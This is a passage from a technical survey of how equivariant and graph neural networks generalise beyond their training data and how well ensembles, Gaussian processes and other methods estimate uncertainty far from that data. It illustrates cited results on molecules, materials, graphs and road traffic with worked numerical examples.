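‖f(g·x) − f*(g·x)‖ = ‖g·(f(x) − f*(x))‖ = ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖.

The error on a transformed input equals the error on the original, however far the transformation moves the input from the training data. This equality relates only inputs on the same orbit, so it doesn't show how the error changes from one orbit to another.

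### Along an orbit and between orbits

Suppose a model must learn a point's squared distance from the origin, and all the training points lie at radius 1 or 2, where the correct answers are 1 and 4. A rotation-invariant model can depend only on the radius r. If it is also linear in r, the only function that fits the data is 3r − 2.

A rotation-invariant model fitted to squared distance from the origin at radii 1 and 2 can learn the formula 3r − 2, where r is the radius. It is correct at every angle at those two radii, even if all the training points lay in one direction. At radius 1.5 it predicts 2.5, close to the true value of 2.25, but at radius 5 it predicts 13 when the true value is 25. At the origin it predicts −2, which is impossible for a squared distance. A model linear in r² is just as symmetric, fits the same data and is correct at every radius, so rotation symmetry is not a reason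 to choose one model over the other.

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) tested the guarantee on small world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Wang trained them on a narrow range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees about one axis, and then evaluated them on held-out examples rotated into other orientations. The table shows the error in unseen orientations divided by the error in familiar ones. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

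| Data | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pushing of a block on a flat surface | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Simulated point clouds in three dimensions | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Recorded movements of a robot arm | 1.00 | 11.4 |

Wang notes that the ratios of 1.00 only confirm that the code is correct, because the theorem guarantees them for any weights, trained or not. The main finding is that the ordinary network failed even though it had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters and fitted the familiar orientations about as well. Training it on rotated copies from the whole group lowered its ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

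In the block-pushing task, the ordinary network still predicted the pusher's position fairly well in new orientations, because the pusher moves almost in proportion to the command. But the network's error in predicting the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

The equivariant network's error was constant across orientations but still large, at about 0.43 with 512 training examples in three dimensions. The experiments ran on a laptop, with equivariant networks of at most about 37,000 parameters. For the robot arm, Wang rotated 40 recordings by computer, so the test does not show whether a real arm mounted sideways would move the same way with gravity pulling on it from a different direction.

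*Alignment from equivariance*, a speculative forum post, suggests expressing moral consistency in language models as equivariance. If a user asks what to do about a person who has embezzled money, changing that person's name should change only the name in the answer. The author calls this a research direction and has no method for building such a principle into a network. Even an exact method would ensure only consistency, since a model that gives equally bad advice about everyone also satisfies the condition.

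### Symmetries seen in only some classes

An ordinary network might learn a symmetry from some kinds of object and apply it to others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who has handled toys in every position but seen heavy furniture in only a few. They trained three standard types of network on rotated handwritten digits. Nine of the digits appeared at all eight angles used, but one digit, such as the 5, never appeared upright.

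All three networks were much less accurate on the missing upright digits than on other new images. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help, but using more angles did.

Perin and Deny explain this using the theory of very wide networks, which behave like kernel methods and predict from similarities between images. When the images form complete orbits, the table of similarities has the same repeating pattern as a shift-equivariant layer, so Fourier analysis gives a simple formula for the error. According to the formula, the network succeeds when the classes are far enough apart and the orbits are dense enough.

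With eight evenly spaced angles, the training images of the 5 that are closest to upright are tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 5 may look more like other digits than like these. With 60 angles, the closest images are tilted by only 6 degrees, and the network classifies the upright 5 correctly by interpolating between images of the same 5. It does not need to have learned from the other nine digits that rotation preserves a digit's identity.

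Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture lacks. This is a strong conclusion, because their theory assumes that the similarities stay fixed during training, and in real networks they change. However, the theory did predict how ordinary-sized networks behaved on the rotated digits. It is also compatible with the success of augmentation in chemistry, where researchers rotate every kind of molecule in the training set.

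### Straight lines beyond the data

The model in the radius example was linear by assumption, but many networks become linear outside their training range without being designed to. The most common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along every direction away from the origin. At distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t.

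The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent with tiny steps. In experiments with networks of ordinary size, the predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data. A rotation-invariant network that passes the radius through ReLU layers would therefore also predict the squared distance incorrectly at large radii.

ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear target if the training data cover every direction. In theory, 20 well-chosen examples are enough for 10 input variables. Errors outside the training range were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training or kept some inputs negative. They relate this to spurious correlations, as in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts.

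A designer can also make a nonlinear task linear by changing the inputs, just as replacing r with r² does in the radius example. Xu and colleagues did this for bodies that attract one another by gravity. Body v, with mass m_v, accelerates body u by an amount proportional to

m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³.

A graph network that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better when it received the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, because it then only had to add the terms. These terms contained no extra information, but computing them required knowing the law of gravity.

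### Shortest paths

The nonlinear part of a task can also go into the architecture. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeating one update at every node:

d_v ← the minimum of d_u + w_uv over all neighbours u.

Here d_u is the shortest distance found so far from the starting point to u, and w_uv is the length of the edge between u and v. If v has two neighbours at distances 3 and 7 from the starting point, connected to v by edges of length 4 and 1 respectively, the two routes to v have lengths 7 and 8, so the new distance is 7.

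If a graph network combines its messages by taking the minimum, the learned function only has to add d_u and w_uv. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it beyond the training range.

If the network sums its messages instead, its learned functions have to reproduce the minimum. One way is to turn each route length a into e^(−5a), add the results, take the logarithm and divide by −5. For routes of 7 and 8, this gives 6.999. But exponentials and logarithms are curved, so a ReLU network can approximate them only over the range of lengths in its training data.

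In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks that used a minimum extrapolated well to larger graphs, new structures and new edge lengths, while networks that used a sum did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs similar to the training graphs. They call the match between a network's operations and an algorithm's steps linear algorithmic alignment. Their proof that it works covers only a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Even for that task the training graphs must be varied. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, so a network trained only on rings may learn the wrong rule.

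Sums and minimums are both invariant to the order of the neighbours, so a designer cannot choose between them on permutation symmetry alone. The designer also has to know something about the algorithm the network is meant to learn.

Even a network with the right architecture could fit the training data in a way that fails outside their range. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, give conditions that rule this out. They train a network with minimum aggregation on a small set of graphs, mostly short paths, and add a penalty η to the training error for every nonzero parameter.

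A network with L layers, whose learned functions have m layers each, can carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. The training graphs are chosen so that no network with fewer can fit them well, and any network that fits them with exactly this number must carry out the algorithm.

If the penalised error is within ε of its lowest possible value, every distance the network computes is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε, where M is the number of training nodes that count towards the error. The theorem requires

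ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K)).

With K, L and m all equal to 2, the sum in brackets is 10, so Mε is below 1/20 and the error is guaranteed to be at most 5 percent. This guarantee holds for graphs of any size and shape, as long as their total edge length is below the large number that stands for "no route found yet".

The lowest possible value is η(mL + mK + K), so a user can check after training whether the guarantee applies. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will reach this value. Nerem and colleagues used a smoother penalty, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and found that the trained network met the condition. The table gives the relative errors, in percent, of two-step networks on random graphs. They ran the same network three times to compute six steps.

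| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 8.8 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 9.5 | 0.41 |

Graph size made little difference to either network over two steps. But without the penalty, errors grew three- to fivefold when the network ran repeatedly.

### Larger graphs

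Most graph tasks have no known algorithm to copy, and a network trained on small graphs may learn a rule that works only on small graphs. For example, suppose a one-layer network is trained to count edges. It gives each node with d neighbours the value a + bd and sums these values over all n nodes. The output is an + 2b|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, so the network counts correctly on every graph if a = 0 and b = ½.

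Suppose a network predicts the number of edges in a graph, |E|, by summing a + b × degree over its n nodes. If all the training graphs are rings, |E| equals n, and any weights with a + 2b = 1 fit. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. On a complete graph of ten nodes, these weights predict 38 edges instead of 45. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves that training a one-layer network on graphs with too little variety leads to such a failure with probability 1.

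They also prove a general result about the colours that the Weisfeiler-Leman test gives to nodes. Suppose a network with d layers can solve a task, and every large graph contains a node whose colour after d rounds of the test never occurs in the small graphs. Then another network, with at most three more layers, solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on all the large ones.

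The theorem shows only that such bad solutions exist, so Yehudai and colleagues tested whether training leads to them. They trained networks on random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes in which each pair had a 30 percent chance of an edge. On graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same chance of an edge, the average node had up to three times as many neighbours, and the error rose sharply. When they lowered the chance to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the networks generalized much better, so most of the difficulty came from unfamiliar neighbourhoods rather than from graph size.

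They then trained on the smallest half of the graphs in each of seven real data sets and tested on the largest tenth. In five of the seven, accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on the large graphs than on new small ones. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods do not explain all of this drop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neighbourhoods in small and large graphs differed by only 0.16 in two sets of molecules where accuracy fell by almost 10 points, but by 0.48 in a set of proteins where accuracy did not fall.

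Pretraining the network to describe neighbourhoods in unlabelled large graphs raised the average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5 to 67.5 percent, compared with 70.0 percent on small ones.

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining when a large input is equivalent to a small one. One option is to add zeros to the small input, and another is to repeat every item the same number of times. The table shows the effect of each option on three ways to combine a set of numbers.

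| Operation | (1, 3) | Zeros added: (1, 3, 0, 0) | Items repeated: (1, 1, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding zeros to a list of numbers doesn't change its sum, and repeating the whole list doesn't change its mean or maximum. Adding zeros does change the maximum when all the numbers are negative.

In this theory, a network is transferable if it gives equivalent inputs the same output and is continuous in a distance that can compare inputs of different sizes. If increasingly large samples from one source approach a limit, the network's outputs do too. Levin and colleagues prove that the gap between the training error and the expected error in the limit shrinks to zero as the training inputs become larger and more numerous. Their bound on this gap depends on a Lipschitz constant and covering numbers, so it can be as loose as the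 earlier bounds for unseen graphs.

The right form of equivalence depends on the task. In experiments, a network that used means was best at estimating a statistical property of a distribution from larger samples, and one that used maximums was best at finding the greatest distance of any point from the origin. A mean over all nodes would also suit the random graphs with a 30 percent chance of an edge, because each node is connected to about 30 percent of the others at any size, but a mean could not count the edges.

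A transferable network also has to be expressive enough for the task. On a task based on triangles, a transferable message-passing network did poorly on large graphs because message passing cannot detect triangles.

### When the edges mislead

Graph networks are built to use edges, but some answers depend only on the nodes. A molecule's mass, for example, depends on its atoms and not on its bonds. A graph network can ignore the edges by giving zero weight to the features of neighbouring nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) found that training does not reliably lead to this solution.

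In one task, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. A graph network was right 94.5 percent of the time when trained with the edges and 97.5 percent when trained without them.

To explain this, they analysed a one-layer network whose output is

w₁·Σx_i + w₂·Σd_i x_i,

where x_i is the feature list of node i and d_i is its number of neighbours. If every node in the training graphs has r neighbours, the output is (w₁ + r w₂)·Σx_i, so the data cannot show how to divide the weight between w₁ and w₂. Gradient descent ends up with w₂ = r w₁.

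With r = 5, a node with d neighbours therefore counts in proportion to 1 + 5d. If every node in a test graph has ten neighbours, they all count equally and the classification stays correct. In a star of 20 nodes, however, the centre counts 96 and each leaf counts 6, although all nodes should count the same. A network trained with r = 5 was 100 percent accurate on other graphs whose nodes all had the same number of neighbours, but only 75.9 percent accurate on stars.

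For some pairs of training and test distributions, more training data of the same kind would not help. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that in these cases a linear graph network trained on infinitely many graphs still has a test error of at least 25 percent, even though the same rule is correct for both distributions.

One remedy is to add edges between nodes that have few neighbours, and to mark them so that the network can distinguish them from the original edges. In one study, this improved all four types of network tested on 11 real data sets. On one of them, a set of enzymes, the best graph network's score rose from 60.9 to 64.0 percent, but a network without edges scored 64.2. The study recommends always training an edgeless version for comparison. This check would also have shown that the early tests of hyperbolic networks were weak.

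### Molecules and materials

A new molecule or material can still lie within the range of the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examines tests that hold out materials according to simple chemical or structural rules. Most of these tests were not very challenging, because many of the held-out materials still lay within the region the training data covered. Good scores on such tests reflect interpolation and can make larger models and data sets seem more beneficial than they are.

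A stricter test is to hold out extreme values of the property being predicted. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten molecular properties. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the held-out molecules as on ordinary test molecules. The weaker models often identified the extreme molecules as unusual and grouped them together, but their predictions levelled off near the edge of the training range.

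Models with more built-in geometry did best. GotenNet, a network that uses three-dimensional structure, led on seven of the ten properties, and MACE led on two. Some models predicted extreme heat capacities and zero-point energies almost as accurately as ordinary values. These quantities roughly add up over the parts of a molecule, so a network that sums contributions from atoms already has the right form, just as a network that takes a minimum has the right form for finding shortest paths. No model did well on the dipole moment or on three properties related to electron energies. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the inputs contain too little information about the electrons.

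Pretraining on large collections of molecules written as text lowered the error of three models by 12 to 35 percent within the range of the training data, but did not significantly improve their predictions of extreme values.

*Known Unknowns* (2025) found that standard models rarely predict values beyond those they were trained on. A method that predicts how a property changes with the difference between two materials or molecules predicted values further outside the training range and was more accurate there.

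Networks that predict forces have a related bias. According to *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026), general-purpose networks systematically make the energy surface too soft outside their training domain, meaning that it curves less than it should.

*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that symmetry does not carry over from one molecule to another. All its test molecules are new combinations of familiar parts.

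| Training molecules | Test molecules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon chains with 2 to 6 carbons | Chains with 7 to 13 carbons | Many networks predict forces well |
| Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids, which combine the two groups | All networks fail |
| Molecules with one acid group | Molecules with two acid groups | Large errors |
| Molecules with two acid groups or two amine groups | Amino acids, with one of each | Large errors |
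| Carboxylic acids | Alcohols and aldehydes | Large errors |

In the last four tasks, errors were often about ten times as large as on new configurations of the training molecules. The networks included MACE, GemNet and others whose predicted energies are exactly invariant to rotation, so a lack of rotational symmetry cannot explain their errors.

Predicting the longer chains is arguably interpolation, because a carbon in the middle of a long chain has much the same surroundings as one in the middle of a six-carbon chain. A carboxylic acid has new local surroundings, since one carbon holds both oxygen groups. But the networks also made large errors on molecules with two acid groups, which have two familiar ends on a familiar chain, so new local surroundings are not the only difficulty.

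Nourollah and colleagues also fine-tuned large networks that other researchers had pretrained on millions of structures. These did not do meaningfully better than networks trained from scratch. The most accurate networks on familiar molecules were not always the most accurate on new ones, so an ordinary test score is an unreliable way to choose a network for new molecules.

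## Uncertainty far from the training data

A wrong prediction about a new molecule does less harm if the chemist knows not to rely on it. The network's uncertainty estimate therefore needs to be large where its errors are large. A built-in symmetry extends the network's confidence to inputs it was not trained on, and a built-in distance can measure how far a new input lies from the training data.

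### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a million times still cannot predict the next toss, because the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the odds of an untested bent coin is epistemic, and it shrinks as the coin is tossed more.

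The usual way to estimate both is a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. In regression, copy m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the total variance is

σ² = (mean of the σ_m²) + (variance of the μ_m).

The first term estimates the aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, each with a variance of 0.5, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.8.

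In classification, entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and zero when one class is certain. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, the whole bit is aleatoric. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", their average is also 50 percent each, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. An ensemble can therefore detect ignorance only when that ignorance makes its networks disagree.

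### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the predictions with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

ECE = mean of |accuracy at confidence p − p|.

If half of a model's predictions have 90 percent confidence and 80 percent accuracy, and the other half have 60 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy, the calibration error is 0.05.

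A calibrated model can still be useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. If 78 percent of nodes belong to one class, a model that predicts that class for every node with 78 percent confidence has no calibration error, but it doesn't distinguish easy nodes from hard ones. Researchers therefore also report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or the probability density for continuous quantities. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since −ln p is 0.69 when the model gave the correct answer 50 percent and 4.6 when it gave it 1 percent.

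### Confidence across an orbit

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label with the same confidence. If the symmetry is correct, its accuracy is also the same on the transformed inputs, so a rotation-invariant classifier that is calibrated on upright images is equally well calibrated on upside-down copies of them.

If a network is built with a symmetry that the task doesn't have, it will be as confident on transformed inputs as on the originals, but its predictions may be wrong. Suppose a digit reader is invariant to half-turns, and its training data contain 6s but no 9s. If it recognises 6s with 99 percent confidence, it will also label 9s as 6s with 99 percent confidence.

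A classifier trained on both digits can avoid this overconfidence by giving each a probability of 50 percent. If 70 percent of an orbit has one label, an invariant classifier can predict that label with 70 percent confidence and be right 70 percent of the time. A wrong symmetry therefore limits accuracy, but the model can still be calibrated on data like its training data.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* proves bounds on how large the calibration error can be. The proof groups inputs by the model's stated confidence. Each group contains whole orbits, because confidence is constant on an orbit, so the earlier formula for the smallest possible error applies to each group separately. With two classes,

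ECE ≤ 1 − m,

where m is the lowest unavoidable error rate in any group.

In one example, a model invariant to reflection classifies 20 points on a circle and must misclassify at least 50 percent of those on the left half and 10 percent of those on the right. If it uses a different confidence for each half, the upper limit on its calibration error is 0.9. If it uses one confidence everywhere, it must misclassify at least 30 percent of all points, and the limit is 0.7. These limits allow almost any calibration error that a real network might have. A symmetry that forces more errors lowers the limit, because a model that is often wrong can't be as underconfident.

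There is also a lower bound. If the accuracy in every group is at least a, any stated confidence below a is too low. The bound is zero for a model that never states a confidence below a, and it is only about 0.001 in the paper's worked example.

The experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. In one, the points formed separate spiral sheets, and a network was constrained to ignore their height. When height mattered for most labels, the network's accuracy was below about 70 percent and its calibration error reached about 0.25. Both improved steadily as ignoring height became correct for more points, while an ordinary network's results hardly changed. The data were designed to show that such harm is possible, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is.

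A second experiment classified galaxies by shape, a task for which rotation is a correct symmetry. Accuracy rose as the networks respected finer rotations, especially in sharp images, but the calibration error went up and down without a clear trend. A correct symmetry can therefore improve accuracy without improving calibration.

A wrong symmetry can also cause a model's error to be mistaken for noise in the data. Suppose the correct answer is exactly 3 for an image and exactly 5 for its mirror image. A mirror-invariant model that predicts a normal distribution does best with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. A user would conclude that the data are noisy and that no model could do better, although a model without the symmetry could be exact. Aleatoric bleed, the paper's term for this, is measured as the squared error in the predicted noise level. Evidential regression, which separately predicts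 uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, does not reliably prevent the confusion, because different splits between the two can fit the data about equally well.

Uncertainty might also help a designer decide how much symmetry to build into a network. *On Equivariant Model Selection through the Lens of Uncertainty* (2025) compared networks with different degrees of symmetry on three-dimensional shapes and small molecules. Choosing networks by measures of uncertainty generally gave the same result as comparing their errors, although a Bayesian measure did so inconsistently.

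### Uncertainty from distance

A Gaussian process makes uncertainty depend on distance explicitly. It treats the unknown values of a function at any set of points as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at two points. Suppose that every value has mean 0 and variance 1 before there are any data, and that k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the points. After one noiseless observation y, the prediction at distance d has

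mean = y·exp(−d²/2) and variance = 1 − exp(−d²).

The variance is zero at the observed point and approaches 1 far away, where the observation provides no information. The mean returns to 0 there, whereas a ReLU network's output would continue in a straight line.

A model's uncertainty far from its training data depends on how the designer chooses to measure distance. Suppose two points on a horseshoe bend in a river are 0.5 kilometres apart in a straight line but 3 kilometres apart along the water. At one of them, the pollution is 2 units above average.

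| Distance used | d | Predicted pollution at the other point | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| Along the river | 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

Pollution travels with the water, so the second row is more sensible here, though the first would be for air temperature. The Gaussian process does not determine which distance is appropriate, and with the wrong one it gives low uncertainty at a point where it has little information.

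### Gaussian processes on curved spaces and graphs

Geodesic distance works in this kernel for the horseshoe because distances along an open curve are the same as distances along a straight line. Joining the ends to make a ring causes a problem. Consider four points spaced 0.5 apart on a ring of length 2. Neighbours have covariance exp(−0.125) = 0.882, and opposite points, at distance 1, have covariance exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The variance of f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ would then be

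4 − 8 × 0.882 + 4 × 0.607 = −0.63.

A variance cannot be negative, so no Gaussian process has this kernel. Spheres have the same problem, because their great circles are rings.

Viacheslav Borovitskiy and colleagues solved it for curved spaces in 2020 and for graphs in 2021. They generalised the Matérn kernels, a standard family for flat space, by building them from the Laplacian instead of from distances. The Laplacian of a closed surface has eigenfunctions φ_n, which are the natural waves on that surface, and eigenvalues λ_n, which are larger for waves that vary faster. The kernel is

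k(x, x′) = (1/C) Σ_n w_n φ_n(x) φ_n(x′), with w_n = (2ν/κ² + λ_n)^(−ν−d/2).

Here κ is the length scale, ν controls smoothness, d is the dimension of the surface and C sets the overall variance. Fast waves get small weights, so the function varies smoothly. For any coefficients a_i, the variance of Σ a_i f(x_i) is

(1/C) Σ_n w_n (Σ_i a_i φ_n(x_i))².

Every term is a positive weight times a square, so no variance can be negative.

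On a graph, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L replace the waves, and the exponent becomes −ν. For a ring of four nodes with ν = 1 and 2ν/κ² = 1, the kernel is the inverse of I + L, up to scale. After rescaling to unit variance, neighbours have a covariance of 3/7 and opposite nodes 2/7. The variance of the alternating sum is now 1.71. Observing one node's value reduces the variance to 0.82 at its neighbours and 0.92 at the opposite node, so uncertainty still grows with distance. Like effective resistance, the kernel depends on all routes between two nodes, not only the shortest.

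*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compares such a process with graph networks on a road network. Each method predicted traffic speeds at unmeasured points from speeds measured elsewhere. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The same normal distribution everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
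| One graph convolutional network (GCN) | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| GCN with random weights (Bayesian) | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Matérn Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the first method, which ignores location, but its uncertainty estimates were much worse. On average, it gave the correct speeds a probability density about 2.8 times lower. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the measured points, where it should have been lowest. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased with distance from the measurements.

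This task suits the Gaussian process unusually well because speeds vary smoothly along roads, the nodes have no informative features, and the benchmark was created to evaluate Gaussian processes on graphs. Graph networks normally do better where rich node features matter.

### Distance-aware neural networks

For photographs and many other kinds of data, no simple distance between raw inputs reflects what matters for the task. Distance-aware networks therefore measure distance between learned features h(x). The best-known is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process on the features.

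SNGP also limits how much the hidden layers distort distances. Suppose a layer computes x + g(x), and g changes by at most *a* times the change in its input, with *a* < 1. The layer then multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Ten layers with *a* = 0.1 preserve at least about 35 percent of every distance. With *a* = 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 0.1 percent, and the layers may map inputs far from the training data very close to it.

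If two inputs have identical features, the Gaussian process treats them as the same input. This is correct for two numberings of the atoms in one molecule, but message passing also gives identical features to some graphs that differ, such as a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. A Gaussian process fitted to the fact that the ring contains no triangles will therefore predict zero triangles for the other graph too, with zero variance. Limiting the later layers cannot fix this, because the two graphs are already indistinguishable after message passing.

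Abbott and colleagues used a related measure, the last-layer prediction rigidity, with PET, which learns rotation symmetry from data. It treats the last layer as a linear regression on fixed features φ, which gives an uncertainty proportional to

φ(x)ᵀ (Σ_i φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x),

where the sum runs over the training data and λ is a small constant. If ten training inputs have the features (1, 0) and λ is 1, a new input with the same features has a value of 1/11, while one with the features (0, 1) has a value of 1. The measure is therefore large when the features point in a direction the training data rarely cover.

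They tested the uncertainty measure on predicted infrared and Raman spectra for 7,184 molecules, ranking each molecule by its most uncertain atom. The most uncertain 5 percent of molecules included 29 of the 32 worst infrared spectra and 24 of the 29 worst Raman spectra. The measure could also locate errors within a molecule. Azulene and naphthalene have the same atoms arranged in different rings, and PET predicts naphthalene well. The two carbons shared by azulene's rings were more than twice as uncertain as any atom in naphthalene, and the vibrations that move them had the largest errors.

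Most of the roughly 360 flagged molecules had accurate predicted spectra, and higher uncertainty did not reliably mean a larger error. The measure is useful for deciding which predictions to check, but it does not provide error bars.

### Why ensembles of graph networks agree

Deep ensembles work well in computer vision, where they typically give the correct answers about 20 percent more probability than a single network does. Vieira and colleagues tested whether graph networks benefit as much. They used eight data sets, including the road network, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table covers six of the eight. The gain in probability is calculated from the two log-likelihoods, and the calibration error runs from 0 to 1.

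| Data set and task | Negative log-likelihood, one network | Five networks | Gain in probability, % | Calibration error, one network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, node classes | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2, node classes | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV, molecule classes | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews, node values | 0.993 | 0.958 | 4 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
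| Chameleon, node values | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9, molecule values | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

Even the small gains came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen network, which removes the information in the networks' disagreement. On Artnetviews and QM9, this did almost as well as the full ensemble. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

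The networks disagreed too little. In the regression tasks, the epistemic variance was well below the aleatoric variance, whereas an earlier study in computer vision had found it about five times as large. The networks had learned nearly the same function, but their weights differed, since a single network with the average of those weights generally did worse than any of them.

Disagreement among the ensemble's networks did not increase enough on unfamiliar nodes either. In one test, the networks were trained on nodes whose neighbours were rarely connected to each other and tested on nodes whose neighbours were often connected. On Artnetviews, the share of the variation explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but the ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3 percent.

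Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the smoothing effect of message passing. All the networks fit the training labels, so they agree at the training nodes. If their predictions also change little along each edge, they have little room to disagree elsewhere. Let ρ be the networks' average Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences in prediction across edges, and let E_min be the lowest energy that fits the labels. If all the networks fit the labels exactly, the total epistemic variance over all nodes satisfies

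V ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ_U.

λ_U is the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian after deleting the rows and columns of the training nodes, and it is small when some nodes are poorly connected to them.

On a path of three nodes whose ends are labelled 0 and 2, a prediction of b at the middle node gives an energy of b² + (2 − b)². This is lowest at b = 1, where it equals 2. Here λ_U is 2, so an average energy of 2.5, which is 0.5 above the minimum, limits the variance at the middle node to 0.25. With 99 unlabelled nodes between the ends, λ_U falls to about 0.001, and the same excess of 0.5 allows a total variance of about 507, or about 5 per node.

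The theorem explains only part of the evidence. It applies to predictions for nodes, so it does not cover MolHIV and QM9, where each prediction is for a whole molecule. It also assumes that ρ is small, which training does not guarantee. The Bayesian network and the ensemble used the same kind of message passing, so the theorem cannot explain why the Bayesian network did so much better on the road data.

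Disagreement among the molecular networks in an ensemble also doesn't reflect errors they all share. Suppose every network makes the same error of 3, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Their disagreement suggests an uncertainty of about 1, but averaging more networks brings the error closer to 3, not to zero. Abbott and colleagues found signs of both shared and independent errors in ensembles of up to eight PET networks that predicted chemical shieldings, the quantities behind nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. As they added networks, the equivariance error kept shrinking but the total error improved less and less, which suggests that the networks shared much of the total error.

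Sharing most of the network to save computation reduced the benefit of averaging an ensemble. Averaging achieved almost nothing when the members shared everything except their output layers, and brought a moderate improvement when they separated after the first message-passing layer. These tests measured accuracy and symmetry, not whether disagreement between members identifies bad predictions. They also concerned shieldings, so they don't show how well an ensemble of interatomic potentials would detect wrong energies and forces on a new kind of molecule.

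### Credal and random-set networks

A single credal network can represent epistemic uncertainty by predicting a lower and an upper probability for each class. These bounds define a set of possible distributions. Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, take the lowest entropy in this set as the aleatoric uncertainty and the difference between the highest and the lowest as the epistemic uncertainty. If the first of two classes has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy lies between 0.97 and 1 bit, so nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the range widens to 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.53 bits.

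Their main version uses each node's states from every layer, not only the last. This matters most when neighbours tend to have different labels, because repeated averaging then mixes the classes and can erase what distinguishes a node.

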